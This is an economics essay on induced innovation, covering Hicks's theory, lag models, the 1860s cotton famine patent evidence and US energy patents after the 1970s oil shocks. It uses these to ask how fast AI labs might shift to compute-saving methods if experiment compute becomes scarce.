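# How fast and how strongly innovation responds to input price shocks, and what this implies for saving compute in AI research

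## Induced innovation, and how its speed and size are measured

Induced innovation is innovation redirected by a change in the relative price or supply of inputs. When labour, fuel or a raw material becomes more expensive, some inventors look for ways to use less of it or to replace it. Economists have studied this response since the 1930s, mostly in agriculture, industry and energy. It could also occur in AI research, where the input is computing power, or compute. AI companies use a good deal of their compute for experiments, which are runs that test research ideas rather than produce a finished model or serve its users. If this experiment compute becomes the scarce input, how soon and how strongly would researchers shift to methods that need less of it?

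Most of the measured responses to input price shocks come from industries other than AI. Researchers have measured different outcomes, including more patents, better products, lower use of the input and a lasting change in the direction of research. A price shock can increase patenting within a year or two without ever causing a lasting change in the direction of research.

### Hicks's hypothesis

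The idea goes back to *The Theory of Wages* (1932), in which the British economist John Hicks argued that a change in relative prices is "itself a spur to invention", and to invention that economises on whatever has become expensive. Hicks wanted to explain why most important inventions seemed to save labour, while clear cases of capital-saving inventions were hard to find (wireless was the standard example). Capital in Europe had grown faster than the labour force for centuries, which made labour relatively expensive, and inventors had responded. Hicks also considered that labour-saving machines might only attract more notice because they cause more social friction, or that the physics of the period might have happened to favour machinery, but thought neither explanation sufficient. He called inventions prompted by price changes induced and all others autonomous, and assumed that the autonomous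 ones do not lean in any particular direction over the long run.

This argument relied on a broad pattern, without measurement. In later empirical work, "autonomous improvement" has come to mean only the improvement that researchers cannot attribute to prices or regulation.

Hicks also saw that invention is only one way of responding to a price change. Buyers and producers can shift toward goods that need little of the expensive input. Firms can adopt methods they already knew about but that were unprofitable at the old prices. The search for new methods comes only after these. Hicks doubted that anyone could cleanly separate invention from the other responses, but the difference matters a great deal for speed, since a known method needs no research.

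The same chapter also distinguishes induced inventions that are profitable only at the new prices from those that would have been profitable all along, had anyone thought of them. Users have reason to drop the first kind if the old prices return, but the second kind can outlast the shock. *Environmental Policy and Technological Change* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2002) describes two schools of thought that differ on how often profit-seeking firms miss inventions of the second kind. One holds that firms invest in research wherever they expect the highest return, so they leave few such inventions undiscovered. The other, which follows the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, holds that firms rely on rules of thumb, so a shock may force them to rethink and find something better. Economists have mostly doubted that this happens often. In one survey of firms facing environmental rules,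 including some that advocates had cited as success stories, most said the rules had cost them money on balance.

### From an idea to its use

In 1942, Joseph Schumpeter divided technological change into three stages that economists still use. Invention is the first development of a new product or process, innovation in the narrow sense is bringing it to market, and diffusion is its gradual adoption by users. Most inventions never reach the market. Jaffe and colleagues point out that a firm can also innovate without inventing anything, by being the first to commercialise an existing idea. Such ideas can make the response to a shock look very quick, because the invention happened years earlier.

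Each stage takes a different amount of time. A laboratory can redirect its inventors in months if they have something to work on. Bringing an invention to market takes further development time, which depends on the product. Diffusion is slower still and typically follows an S-shaped curve, with few adopters at first, then many, then few again. One explanation is that potential users differ, so the technology becomes profitable for some long before others. Another is that people learn of it from existing users, so it spreads like a disease. In the second explanation, the share of potential users who have adopted, f, grows at a rate of βf(1 − f), where β measures how contagious the technology is. With β at 0.5 a year, adoption takes almost nine years to go from 10 to 90 percent. A higher input price makes adoption more profitable and so raises β, but the curve stays S-shaped.

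How long innovation takes to respond depends on which response researchers measure. One who counts patents and one who measures the fuel that factories burn may report different times, and both may be right.

### Measuring the size of a response

The usual measure of the response's size is the price elasticity of innovation, which is the percentage change in some measure of innovation that follows a one percent change in the price of an input. If the price of copper rises 10 percent and inventors then file 2 percent more copper-saving patents a year, the elasticity is 0.2. For large shocks the percentages compound, so at a constant elasticity of 0.2, doubling the price raises patents by about 15 percent (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15), not 20. This elasticity is for patents only, and we can't infer from it how much less copper people use.

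The elasticity of substitution, which Hicks introduced in the same book, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero if a unit of output always needs the same amount of each input, and infinite if the two inputs are interchangeable. In modern terms, it is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by one percent. Suppose machine time becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to labour. With an elasticity of 2, firms cut machine time per worker by about 17 percent, and their spending on machines falls relative to wages. With an elasticity of 0.5, they cut it by only about 5 percent, and their relative spending on machines rises. Economists call inputs gross substitutes when the elasticity is above one and gross complements when it is below one.

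As Hicks noted, the elasticity of substitution rises when an invention lets firms use less of an expensive input. Two inputs can therefore be hard to substitute for each other in the year of a price shock and much easier to substitute a decade later, partly because of induced innovation.

### Measuring its speed

Innovation responds to price shocks over several years, so researchers separate the short-run elasticity (the response within the first year) from the long-run elasticity (the response once all delayed effects have arrived). The most common way to connect the two is the geometric lag, also called the Koyck model, which assumes that each year's effect is a fixed fraction L of the previous year's.

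If the first-year effect is b and each later year adds L times what the year before added, the long-run effect is b + bL + bL² + … = b/(1 − L). After n years, a share 1 − Lⁿ of the response has arrived, so the response never quite finishes. The median lag, the time by which half of it has arrived, is ln(0.5)/ln(L) years. Pollock, in *The Geometric Lag Scheme*, likens this to the half-life of a radioactive substance. The mean lag, L/(1 − L), is the average delay, with each year's delay weighted by the share of the response that falls in that year.

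If L = 0.5 and the first-year elasticity is 0.1, the second year adds 0.05, the third adds 0.025, and the total approaches 0.2. Half of the response has arrived by the end of the first year, so the median lag is one year. The mean lag is also one year, but its formula treats first-year effects as having no delay. At higher values of L, the mean lag is longer than the median because a long tail of late effects raises it.

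| L | Long-run effect as a multiple of the first-year effect | Median lag (years) | Mean lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 9.0 |

*Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003) gives an L of 0.829 for US energy patents. By these formulas, the median lag is about 3.7 years.

Kuan-Pin Lin (2010), in *Distributed Lag Models*, derives this geometric pattern of fading effects from two different explanations. In the first, people predict the future price from a weighted average of past prices, so a sudden jump changes their expectations only gradually. In the second, they know immediately how much they want to change, but can make only part of the change each year. Both explanations may fit the data equally well. If slow expectations cause the delay, a shortage that everyone believes will last should bring a faster response than past price swings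 did, but not much faster if the delay comes from retraining people and rebuilding equipment.

Expectations about prices matter especially for research, because its returns come late. Popp, Newell and Jaffe (2010), in *Energy, the Environment, and Technological Change*, give the example of a firm planning research on fuel cells for cars. Its decision depends on the price of carbon emissions it expects a decade or more from now, and hardly at all on today's price. A price spike that everyone expects to be brief may therefore induce very little innovation.

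The geometric form always puts the largest effect first. This is plausible for patent applications but much less so for new products, which may take two years to reach the shops. De Boef and Keele (2008), in *Taking Time Seriously*, show that imposing the form where it does not hold biases the estimates of the long-run effect and of both lags. They recommend starting with a more general model and testing the restrictions that reduce it to the simpler one. More than 85 percent of the 73 articles they reviewed in political science journals had not tested their restrictions. An estimated lag may therefore depend a good deal on the assumed form, even when it is reported to two decimals.

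### What patents record

Much of the evidence on induced innovation consists of patent counts. Patent records are public, go back a long way, and are sorted into fine technical classes. They also need to be interpreted with care, and the standard guide is *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (Griliches, 1990).

Researchers date patents by when the application was filed, because the grant date also depends on how fast the Patent Office works. Of about 104,000 applications filed in the United States in 1980, the office had granted some 65,000 by the end of 1984, and it granted more after that. Griliches concluded that the fall in US patents granted during the 1970s, which looked like a decline in inventiveness, was an artifact of tight budgets at the Patent Office.

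Many patents also protect trivial improvements, while a few prove extremely valuable, so a count describes the average patent and can rise even when inventors have produced little of use. Counts also miss the inventions that firms keep secret. Patent classes can mislead too, because the patent office designed them for examiners rather than economists. For example, one subclass on dispensing liquids covered both a water pistol and a holy water dispenser.

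Inventors tend to apply for patents early in a research project, before most of the development money is spent. This makes patents a good early signal of where research effort is going, but they can also jump after a price shock when no product exists, and perhaps none ever will. Griliches reports that differences in research spending account for around 90 percent of the variation in patenting between firms, but only about 30 percent of the year-to-year variation within a firm. Studies of price shocks depend on changes over time, for which patents are a noisier measure of research effort.

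### The need for a comparison

Input-saving patents can rise after a price shock for reasons unrelated to the shock. Patenting as a whole may have become cheaper or more fashionable, or a scientific advance may have made input-saving inventions easier to develop. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that the shock did not affect to estimate what would have happened without it.

To control for changes in overall patenting, Popp measured each energy technology's patents as a share of all successful domestic applications. If a change in the law makes everyone patent 5 percent more, that share doesn't change. Or suppose that patents for saving an expensive input rise from 100 to 150 a year, while other patents in the same industry rise from 1,000 to 1,200. The raw increase is 50 percent, but after adjusting for the 20 percent rise in other patents, the increase that could be due to the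 shock is 25 percent (1.5/1.2 = 1.25).

This works only if the comparison group is unaffected. If inventors leave that group for input-saving work, its patents fall and the gap overstates how much new invention took place. The gap may still be a fair measure of a change in the direction of invention. The choice of comparison group should depend on which of the two a researcher wants to measure, and it is worth checking in each study whether it did.

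### Experiment compute and its shadow price

The input also needs careful definition in the AI case. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on research and development compute with what they spent on the final training runs of released models. Final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies, over roughly the following year. The remainder is only an upper limit on spending on experiments, because it also covers generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released. The figures are estimates with wide margins of error. Experiments also tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of computation is probably smaller than their share of spending.

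Compute is scarce here if researchers have more experiments worth running than chips to run them on, even if its quantity is growing. Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's listing *Our latest work*.

In that situation the market price of a chip-hour is a poor guide to what it is worth inside the laboratory. Economists instead use the shadow price, which is the value to the user of one more unit of a rationed input. Say a laboratory rents chips at $2 an hour but cannot get any more this year. If the best experiment it turned down would have yielded results worth $12 per chip-hour, the shadow price is $12, and the incentive to look for compute-saving methods depends on that figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that a developer divides labour and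 compute so as to get the most research out of them. Under that assumption, moving chips between experiments would not produce more research, and the shadow price is the same throughout the laboratory. Where managers hand out chips by habit or seniority, one team may have too few while another wastes some of its share, and their incentives to economise will be very different.

The shadow price can also jump while the rental price stays the same. If AI systems do more of the work of devising and coding experiments, more experiments will be waiting for chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) names experiment compute as a possible bottleneck for this reason, provided that experiment compute and AI capabilities are strong complements. The two economic models in Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) give opposite results on whether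 they are.

Outsiders cannot observe a shadow price. Researchers who study pollution control have long had the same problem. They would like to know how much a firm thinks it gains by polluting less, but Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004) explain in *Technology Policy for Energy and the Environment* that they have to use proxies such as regulations, spending on abatement or the price of fuel. For compute, the obvious proxy is the rental price, which could be badly misleading. If the rental price rises by 10 percent while the shadow price doubles, and work on compute-saving methods grows by 20 percent, the elasticity is about 1.9 measured against the rental price but under 0.3 measured against the shadow price.

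## British cotton machinery during the cotton famine, 1861 to 1865

In 1860 cotton textiles were Britain's largest manufacturing industry and its largest export. The 1861 census counted 456,646 cotton workers in England and Wales, nearly a tenth of everyone in manufacturing. Cotton does not grow in Britain, so the mills depended entirely on imports. The southern United States supplied 77 percent of the imports, India 17 percent, and Brazil and Egypt about 3 percent each.

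The American Civil War began in April 1861, and the North immediately declared a blockade of the Southern ports. The blockade was porous at first but tightened as the Union Navy grew. The Confederate government worsened the shortage by holding cotton back, hoping to force Britain to intervene. Output in the British cotton industry fell by as much as half. Factory inspectors, whose reports Karl Marx quoted in *Capital Vol. III Part I*, found in October 1862 that 51 percent of cotton workers in Lancashire and Cheshire had no work and only 11 percent worked full time. Historians call the slump the Lancashire Cotton Famine.

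The cotton famine was a four-year shock, large and expected by few people. The British government, which believed strongly in free markets, hardly intervened in the cotton trade. These conditions make the famine unusually good for studying how inventors respond to a shortage. Hanlon (2015) did so in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, using patents, a machine maker's order books and cotton prices. A 2014 version of the paper and its published supplement contain most of the detail.

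Part of the slump would have come even without the cotton shortage, because the mills had produced far too much in 1860. The inspectors thought the world's markets took two to three years to absorb the excess. The historian Eugene Brady argued in 1963 that this glut, rather than a lack of cotton, caused the fall in production. Hanlon rejects this because imports fell sharply and the mills ran down their stocks heavily. The dispute matters less for innovation, since a glut of cloth gives inventors no particular reason to work on machines for cleaning Indian cotton.

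### Why Indian cotton was hard to use

India was the only other major supplier. Its share of British cotton imports rose from 17 percent in 1860 to 34 percent in 1861 and 74 percent in 1862. Its share of the cotton that mills used lagged behind, at 15 percent in 1861 and 59 percent in 1862, probably because much of the Indian cotton arrived late in 1861 and the mills put off using it for as long as they could.

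Raw cotton goes through several machines before it is spun. A gin separates the seeds from the fibres, usually in the region where the cotton grows. At the mill, an opener beats the compressed cotton into a loose fleece and knocks out the heavier dirt. A scutcher beats it again and forms it into a continuous sheet. A carding machine then pulls the fibres apart thoroughly and removes most of the remaining dirt.

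Indian cotton caused trouble at each of these steps. Its seeds were unusually small and clung to the fibre. Indian growers removed them with the churka, a cheap hand-operated device that was slow and often did the job badly. The American saw gin tended to cut up the fibres, which were already shorter than American ones. Shippers pressed the cotton tightly for the long voyage, so it was hard to open on arrival. The plants were leafier, and middlemen on the way to port added dirt or salt water to increase the weight. High prices seem to have made this worse. In April 1862 a Bombay newspaper complained that sellers were wetting bales in the sea and loading them with stones.

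British machinery was suited to American cotton. The bottleneck in using Indian cotton was removing the seeds and dirt without ruining the fibres. By the later stages of production, the mill had either done this or thrown the cotton away.

The mills also coped in ways that needed no invention. They spun finer yarn, which takes less cotton, and made up the weight of the cloth with size, the paste that stiffens threads for weaving. One new kind of size turned 15 pounds of raw material into 20 pounds of cloth. They also mixed waste back into the Indian cotton and ran their machines more slowly. These methods saved cotton quickly but hurt customers and workers. The yarn was so brittle that weavers had to mend broken threads at least ten times as often as before. Patent counts leave out known methods like these, which Hicks expected firms to turn to before searching for new ones.

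### A threefold rise in patents

Hanlon built the patent data from about 1,500 pages of printed British records. The Patent Office had already sorted patents by type of machine, and the main analysis uses 22 groups within preparation and spinning, from 1855 to 1876. Three of these groups relate to the bottleneck: gins; openers and scutchers suitable for cotton; and the parts of carding machines that remove dirt. The other 19, which include spindles, bobbins and combing machines, are the comparison. Hanlon read the abstracts of all 331 patents for openers and scutchers to exclude those meant for flax, rags and other materials.

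The patents are dated by application. The Patent Office did not examine applications in this period, and nearly all of them became patents. An application cost £25, a substantial sum at the time, which probably discouraged worthless ones.

Hanlon averaged each group's yearly patents over three periods (1855 to 1860, 1861 to 1865, and 1866 to 1876), took logarithms, and estimated how much more patenting rose during the war in the three Indian-cotton groups than in the other 19. The coefficient is 1.127 when the war years are compared with the years before and after, and 1.254 when they are compared with the pre-war years alone. These are differences in logarithms, so patenting of machinery for Indian cotton ran at 3.1 (e^1.127) to 3.5 (e^1.254) times the rate expected if it had moved in line with other spinning technology.

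The raw counts follow a similar pattern. Before the war, patents in the three groups equalled about 4 to 6 percent of those in the other groups. The ratio rose above 15 percent during the war, peaked in 1863, and was back to 6 percent by 1867.

With three periods of equal weight, the two coefficients imply that patenting for Indian cotton in 1866 to 1876, relative to the other groups, was about 30 percent above its pre-war level. Most of the wartime increase had therefore disappeared. Some of the remaining 30 percent may reflect an unusually low starting point, since the Indian Rebellion of 1857 and 1858 had disrupted supplies and perhaps discouraged inventors.

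Patenting in preparation and spinning as a whole rose substantially during the war, while patenting in weaving and in all other technologies did not. At least some of the increase in patents for these machines was therefore additional to what the spinning industry would have patented anyway, rather than a shift away from other spinning machines. The inventors may still have come from other fields.

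The main weakness is the small sample. The three groups contain 370 patents over 22 years, or about 17 a year. The standard error on the first coefficient is 0.276, which gives a conventional 95 percent range of roughly 1.8 to 5.3 times. With only three treated groups, that range may be too narrow.

Hanlon checked this in two ways. He first estimated the effect for all 1,540 possible sets of three groups out of the 22, treating each set as if it were the one for Indian cotton. If the result were a fluke, many of these sets should have shown an effect as large. The p-value was zero to three decimals. The second test allows far more for chance by using a t-distribution with between two and three degrees of freedom. It gives p-values of 0.044 and 0.049, only just under the usual threshold of 0.05, though Hanlon considers this test very conservative.

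The estimate also stays similar in size when different sets of patents are used. Dropping the 1,832 patents (out of 4,174) that appear in more than one group lowers the coefficient only to 1.098. Counting only patents with "cotton" in the title gives 1.139, although the conservative p-value rises to 0.089. Dupraz later reproduced the results of another paper on the cotton famine that Hanlon co-wrote, but that paper is about deaths in the cotton districts and does not use these patents.

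Two measures of patent quality help check whether patent counts rose only because people patented trivial ideas in a panic. The first is renewal. Owners had to pay £50 to keep a patent alive after three years, and fewer than 18 percent did. Among renewed patents, those for Indian cotton rose 3.8 times compared with the years before and after, and 6.1 times compared with the years before, a larger increase than among patents as a whole. The increase appears even among patents that came up for renewal after the war, when the shortage no longer gave owners a reason to pay. The second measure counts the patents that *Newton's London Journal*, a monthly for inventors, chose to describe, and these rose 2.4 times. Both increases have p-values of 0.052 or less in the test that tries every possible set of three groups, but neither reaches the usual threshold in the conservative test. This suggests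 that good patents rose along with the rest, with weaker evidence that they rose faster.

### Carding machines first, gins last

Patents for removing dirt in carding machines rose first. Patents for openers and scutchers peaked in 1862 and 1863, and patents for gins peaked in 1863 and 1864.

| Technology | Patents, 1855–1876 | Timing of the response | Wartime increase relative to other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
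| Carding machines, dirt removal | 53 | Rose first | 2.9 times |
| Openers and scutchers for cotton | 195 | Peak in 1862–63 | 1.8 times |
| Gins | 122 | Peak in 1863–64 | 5.5 times |

*The increases convert the separate coefficients in Hanlon's supplement, which compare the war with the years on both sides. Hanlon treats them as suggestive only, because each depends on a single group.*

The three separate coefficients average 1.127, the figure reported above, and gins account for at least half of that result. Gins responded the most, although they were the slowest to respond.

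Hanlon gives two reasons for the order. First, many carding and opening patents covered changes to one part of a machine that British firms already understood well, and mills could fit the new part to machines they owned. Gin patents, by contrast, often covered entirely new machines and sometimes a new principle. Second, British firms had little experience with gins, because American growers used American-made ones and Indian growers used local hand tools.

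The order books of Dobson & Barlow, a machine maker in Bolton with 1,600 workers, show wartime demand for both altered carding machines and gins. During the war the firm received 53 orders to alter existing carding machines, covering at least 1,085 of them. The surviving pre-war books, from November 1860 to March 1861, contain no such orders. Sales of new carding machines were modest, so the mills improved their carding equipment mostly by modifying it. The firm had no gin orders before the war, but from 1862 gins became an important part of its business.

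A lag of two or three years for gins fits their earlier history. Hanlon's 2013 draft notes that Eli Whitney invented, patented and began selling the original American cotton gin within two years of first visiting a Southern plantation. Inventors developed two other gins in response to the financial panic of 1837 and received US patents for them in 1840.

### From patents to working machines

Dobson & Barlow built four gin designs in about four years, starting with the Excelsior, then the Macarthy, the Improved Portable Hand Gin and the Knife Roller Gin. The portable gin appeared in December 1863, a month after the firm applied for a gin patent. The firm applied for two more in January 1865 and began switching to the knife roller soon afterwards. Patent protection started on the day of application, so the firm had no reason to delay selling a design once it had applied. Hanlon could not match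 the machines to patents because the order books do not describe how the machines worked, but the dates suggest that the firm patented designs it was about to build.

The firm's earliest gins apparently needed little invention, because it seems to have started with publicly available designs and patented its own only from 1863. Macarthy's roller gin was patented in 1840, so the firm's second model was probably based on an idea more than twenty years old. Existing designs let the firm start production before its new ones were ready. Not every model it introduced was an advance, since the portable hand gin sold less well than the others.

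Gins show the largest increase, but some gin patents may reflect worldwide demand for gins rather than the special problems of Indian cotton. Dobson & Barlow sent gins to Egypt, Turkey, Syria and Brazil, as well as to British traders who presumably shipped them to India and elsewhere. Every region that expanded its cotton crop needed gins, and many of the world's existing ones were stuck in the American South. The concern about worldwide demand applies less to openers and carding machines, and at least one 1862 patent was specifically for opening the tightly compressed Indian bales.

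The best evidence on whether the machines helped is the amount of cotton that mills wasted, measured as the weight of raw cotton they consumed minus the weight of yarn they produced. This waste includes dirt in the bales as well as fibre that the machines damaged.

Hanlon's calculation assumes that overall waste rose between 1860 and 1862 only because the mills used more Indian cotton, which made up 7 percent of consumption in 1860 and 59 percent in 1862. Under this assumption, overall waste was 0.07w + 0.93v in 1860 and 0.59w + 0.41v in 1862, where w is the waste rate for Indian cotton and v is the rate for all other cotton, which was mostly American. Solving the two equations with the recorded waste gives rates of 22 percent for Indian cotton and 9.6 percent for other cotton. These rates correspond to overall waste of about 10.5 percent in 1860 and 16.9 percent in 1862.

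After 1862, overall waste fell faster than it would have if the two waste rates had stayed the same and only the share of Indian cotton had declined. If the difference is attributed to Indian cotton, its waste rate was 15.5 to 17.9 percent by 1866 to 1868, a reduction of 19 to 30 percent.

Patenting had tripled, but the reduction in waste increased the yarn from each pound of Indian cotton by only 5 to 8 percent. A mill that wastes 22 percent of its cotton gets 78 pounds of yarn from 100 pounds. At the later waste rates of 15.5 to 17.9 percent, it gets 82.1 to 84.5 pounds. The new machines may have brought other benefits that the waste figures do not cover, such as faster ginning.

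The starting point of the calculation is credible because it closely matches a contemporary estimate. A factory inspector's report from October 1863, which Marx quotes in *The Effect of Price Fluctuations*, put the waste from Indian cotton at 25 percent, about 12.5 points more than from American, and Hanlon's two rates differ by 12.4 points. It is harder to tell what caused the improvement. Friedrich Engels, who edited Marx's manuscript, noted that waste from American cotton also often rose in the later years of the war, so not all of the change came from India. Mills were also respinning their waste, which yields more yarn from the same raw cotton without any new machine. Some of the improvement may have come from sellers putting fewer stones in the bales.

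### The price of Indian cotton

If new machinery made Indian cotton more useful, mills should have become willing to pay more for it. Hanlon compared its price with that of Upland Ordinary, a lower-quality American grade and its closest competitor. From 1852 to 1858, Indian cotton sold for about 84 percent of the American price. This fell to 76 percent in 1862, when the supply of Indian cotton surged, but rose to 88 percent in 1863. It then stayed near or above the pre-war level until 1873, even though Indian cotton was still far more plentiful relative to American cotton than before the war.

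In monthly prices, the rebound starts in October 1862. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton help to rule out some other explanations. Both also became more abundant relative to American cotton, but their supplies were too small to attract much invention, and their relative prices stayed low, except that Egyptian cotton's rose for a while after 1865, when its harvest was poor. By 1863 the ratio of Indian to American prices was 0.25 higher than it would have been if it had moved with the Brazilian and Egyptian ratios. The prices are for fixed grades, so better cotton does not explain the improvement.

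The relative price of Indian cotton began its lasting rise in October 1862, which is suspiciously early for new machinery to be the cause. Gin patents had not yet peaked, and the mills' waste was at its worst that year. Hanlon answers that many carding and opening patents already existed, and that traders could store cotton for up to a year and so could buy it in anticipation of better machines. But a market panic also ended that month. Cotton prices had soared from May to September, and Indian prices rose later than American ones, so the relative price fluctuated for reasons unrelated to technology. The ten years of high relative prices that followed are better evidence than the exact month they began.

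A comparison with an earlier shortage supports this. In 1858, after the Indian Rebellion, Britain received only 361,000 bales of Indian cotton, and the cotton's relative price was high. In 1866 the relative price was about as high, even though 1,866,610 bales were on the market.

Daron Acemoglu's 2002 model of directed technical change helps explain how a price can hold up despite a large increase in supply. More Indian cotton means more customers for machines that process it, which attracts inventors. But it also makes Indian cotton and its yarn cheaper, which makes those machines less valuable. The elasticity of substitution between Indian and American cotton, σ, determines which effect is stronger. If the supply of Indian cotton relative to American cotton is multiplied by Z, the model predicts that in the long run the technology for Indian cotton, relative to American, is multiplied by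 Z^(σ − 1), and its relative price by Z^(σ − 2).

If the relative supply doubles and σ = 2, relative technology also doubles and the relative price returns to its starting level, which is close to what happened. If σ = 0.5, relative technology falls by about 30 percent because inventors concentrate on the scarce American cotton. The economist Douglas Irwin estimated σ at 1.96 for these two kinds of cotton. Hanlon's own estimates, which use the weather in the American South to isolate changes in supply, range from 13 to 55. These also indicate that the two were easy to substitute, but they cannot be taken literally in this model, where σ = 13 would imply a 4,000-fold change in relative technology after relative supply doubled. Hanlon accepts that none of the estimates is precise enough for a proper test of the theory.

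Hanlon does not report a price elasticity of innovation, but we can estimate one very roughly. The inspector's report of October 1863 lists cotton at 2 shillings a pound, compared with 5 or 6 pence for American cotton in earlier years, so the price had more than quadrupled. If that increase tripled patenting, the elasticity is about 0.8. The average wartime price was lower, which would make the elasticity higher. This estimate measures invention for the substitute, so it is weak evidence of how strongly inventors would respond by saving the expensive input itself.

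### Other ways to read the evidence

Inventors mostly made Indian cotton easier to use and did little to reduce the amount of American cotton needed to make a pound of yarn. By Hanlon's calculation, the waste rate for cotton from outside India was 9.9 to 10.1 percent in 1866 to 1868, slightly above the initial 9.6 percent. There was also little to gain from reducing this waste, since eliminating it would have saved less than a tenth of the cotton, whereas India offered a second supply. In AI research, the counterpart would be finding better ways to use inferior or unfamiliar chips, rather than designing experiments that need less compute.

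Inventors may also have responded to experience more than to prices. Once mills were using Indian cotton and engineers were building machines for it, both would have noticed problems and found solutions, even without a deliberate search. Hanlon considers this learning by doing the most serious alternative explanation and leaves it open. It fits Dobson & Barlow's succession of gins and a factory inspector's comment in October 1863 that "Machinery has improved, the material is better understood". It is less convincing for the first patents, which began to rise in 1861, when Indian cotton was still only 15 percent of what the mills consumed and few people had much experience with it. It seems most likely that anticipation led to the early changes to carding machines and experience added more later.

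Invention can respond sooner than learning by doing, because inventors can act on an expected shortage before it arrives, while learning by doing begins only once people are using the substitute in quantity.

Patents for combing machines, which also produce a lot of waste, did not rise. If inventors had wanted to reduce waste of any kind, and Indian cotton happened to be where most of it was, those patents should have risen as well.

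Expectations of a lasting shortage probably also encouraged the switch to gins in 1862 and 1863. In May 1861 *The Economist* still saw no danger to the cotton crop unless Southern society itself broke down. By August 1862 it expected Southern cotton to be "smaller and costlier" for some time, perhaps for ever, whenever the war ended. Many people doubted that the South could match its earlier output without slavery. A mill could justify altering a carding machine even if the war ended within a year or two, but a firm designing a new gin needed demand to last longer. The switch came as people were starting to expect a lasting shortage, but gins were also harder to design, which would have caused much the same delay.

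British imports of American cotton stayed low until 1870, and imports of Indian cotton stayed high into the mid-1870s. Patenting had returned nearly to its old pattern by 1867, well before the cotton supply did. Perhaps inventors had solved the worst problems by then, or perhaps they foresaw that the mills would go back to American cotton. The machines they had designed remained available, and British firms sold textile machinery all over the world. After the Suez Canal opened in 1869, much of India's cotton went to continental Europe instead of Britain, so foreign spinners may have gained more from the new machinery than the Lancashire mills whose cotton shortage had prompted it.

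## US energy patents after the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut output and stopped shipping oil to the United States, and the price of crude roughly quadrupled within a few months. The Iranian Revolution set off a second steep rise in 1979. Overall energy prices, which also depend on coal, gas and electricity, moved more slowly and peaked in 1981.

The cotton famine lasted four years, which is too short to show how inventors respond when an input stays expensive. Energy stayed expensive for over a decade, and US patent records from those years are detailed enough to follow individual technologies. The best-known estimate of the response comes from the economist David Popp, whose *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) used US patents from 1970 to 1994. An earlier draft with the same title (Popp, 1999) contains the yearly patent counts and several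 alternative regressions that help in judging the final result.

### Counting energy patents

The US Patent Office sorts inventions into more than 50,000 subclasses. For the draft, Popp sorted the energy-related subclasses into 22 groups. Eleven cover energy supply, such as solar power, wind power and liquid fuel made from coal, and eleven cover energy demand, such as heat exchangers, heat pumps and the reuse of industrial waste heat. The 2002 article covers 11 technologies, some from each category.

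Popp counted patents by year of application. He left out patents held by government agencies, and he included only those granted to Americans because foreign inventors respond to conditions in their own countries.

| Technology | 1972 | 1975 | 1978 | 1981 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar energy | 10 | 218 | 333 | 208 | 26 |
| Batteries for solar energy | 13 | 63 | 142 | 119 | 41 |
| Coal liquefaction | 27 | 45 | 114 | 100 | 16 |
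| Wind power | 7 | 37 | 39 | 37 | 6 |
| Heat pumps | 8 | 8 | 32 | 30 | 18 |
| Heat exchange, general | 340 | 418 | 479 | 382 | 337 |
| Fuel cells | 33 | 38 | 42 | 54 | 60 |
| Continuous casting of metal | 67 | 46 | 40 | 43 | 33 |
| All 22 groups | 656 | 1,054 | 1,425 | 1,157 | 757 |

*Selected groups from the 1999 draft. The last row adds up all 22.*

Solar patenting responded most strongly. Americans applied for 10 solar patents in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975, and annual applications peaked at 367 in 1977. The embargo began only in October 1973, so it probably explains little of the increase in 1973, but the later increases are hard to explain without it.

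The two solar groups account for almost 60 percent of the increase in all energy patents between 1972 and 1978. Heat exchange, a mature field that started with far more patents, grew by about 40 percent, and continuous casting shrank. Popp gives reasons for some of the groups that did not follow energy prices. Continuous casting mainly saves metal, so its patents depend on the price of ore. Fuel cells became attractive in the 1980s because electric utilities had built too many large power plants and wanted smaller units that they could add as needed.

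Popp measures each technology's share of all patents, which corrects for the large changes in total American patenting that make raw counts misleading. Successful domestic applications fell from 54,894 in 1971 to 31,548 in 1985, then recovered to 59,032 by 1990. Between 1971 and 1985, heat-exchange patents fell from 423 to 286, but their share of all patents rose from 0.77 to 0.91 percent.

### Measuring useful knowledge

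The regression relates the logarithm of this share to the logarithm of energy prices, so the price coefficient is an elasticity. It also controls for federal spending on energy research, technology-specific influences such as the ore price, and the amount of useful knowledge available to inventors.

For this last control, which is unusual, Popp used patent citations to estimate how useful each year's patents turned out to be. Each patent lists the earlier patents it draws on. Because a patent collects more citations when many others follow it, Popp divided the number of citations by the number of possible ones. If inventors received 200 solar patents in 1975 and applied for 100 more in 1980, there are 20,000 possible citations from the second set to the first, so 60 actual citations would give a citation probability of 0.3 percent.

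This probability also depends on the age of the cited patents and on citation habits, which changed as computers made old patents easier to find. After adjusting for both, the draft scores each year's patents in a technology, with the 1970 score set to 1. The regression then uses the previous year's score as a measure of how productive research was likely to be. The 2002 article instead uses citations to build a stock of past knowledge, in which patents count for more if later inventors were more likely to cite them.

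### A small first-year effect and a long tail

Popp's 2003 summary reports a long-run elasticity of 0.354, together with the adjustment coefficient of 0.829 that serves as L in the geometric lag.

The first-year elasticity is 0.354 × (1 − 0.829), or about 0.06. By the end of year five, 1 − 0.829⁵, or 61 percent, of the response has occurred. The table applies the same formula to a lasting doubling of energy prices.

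| End of year | Share of the full response | Elasticity so far | Increase in patents' share after prices double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.06 | 4% |
| 2 | 31% | 0.11 | 8% |
| 5 | 61% | 0.22 | 16% |
| 10 | 85% | 0.30 | 23% |
| All years | 100% | 0.354 | 28% |

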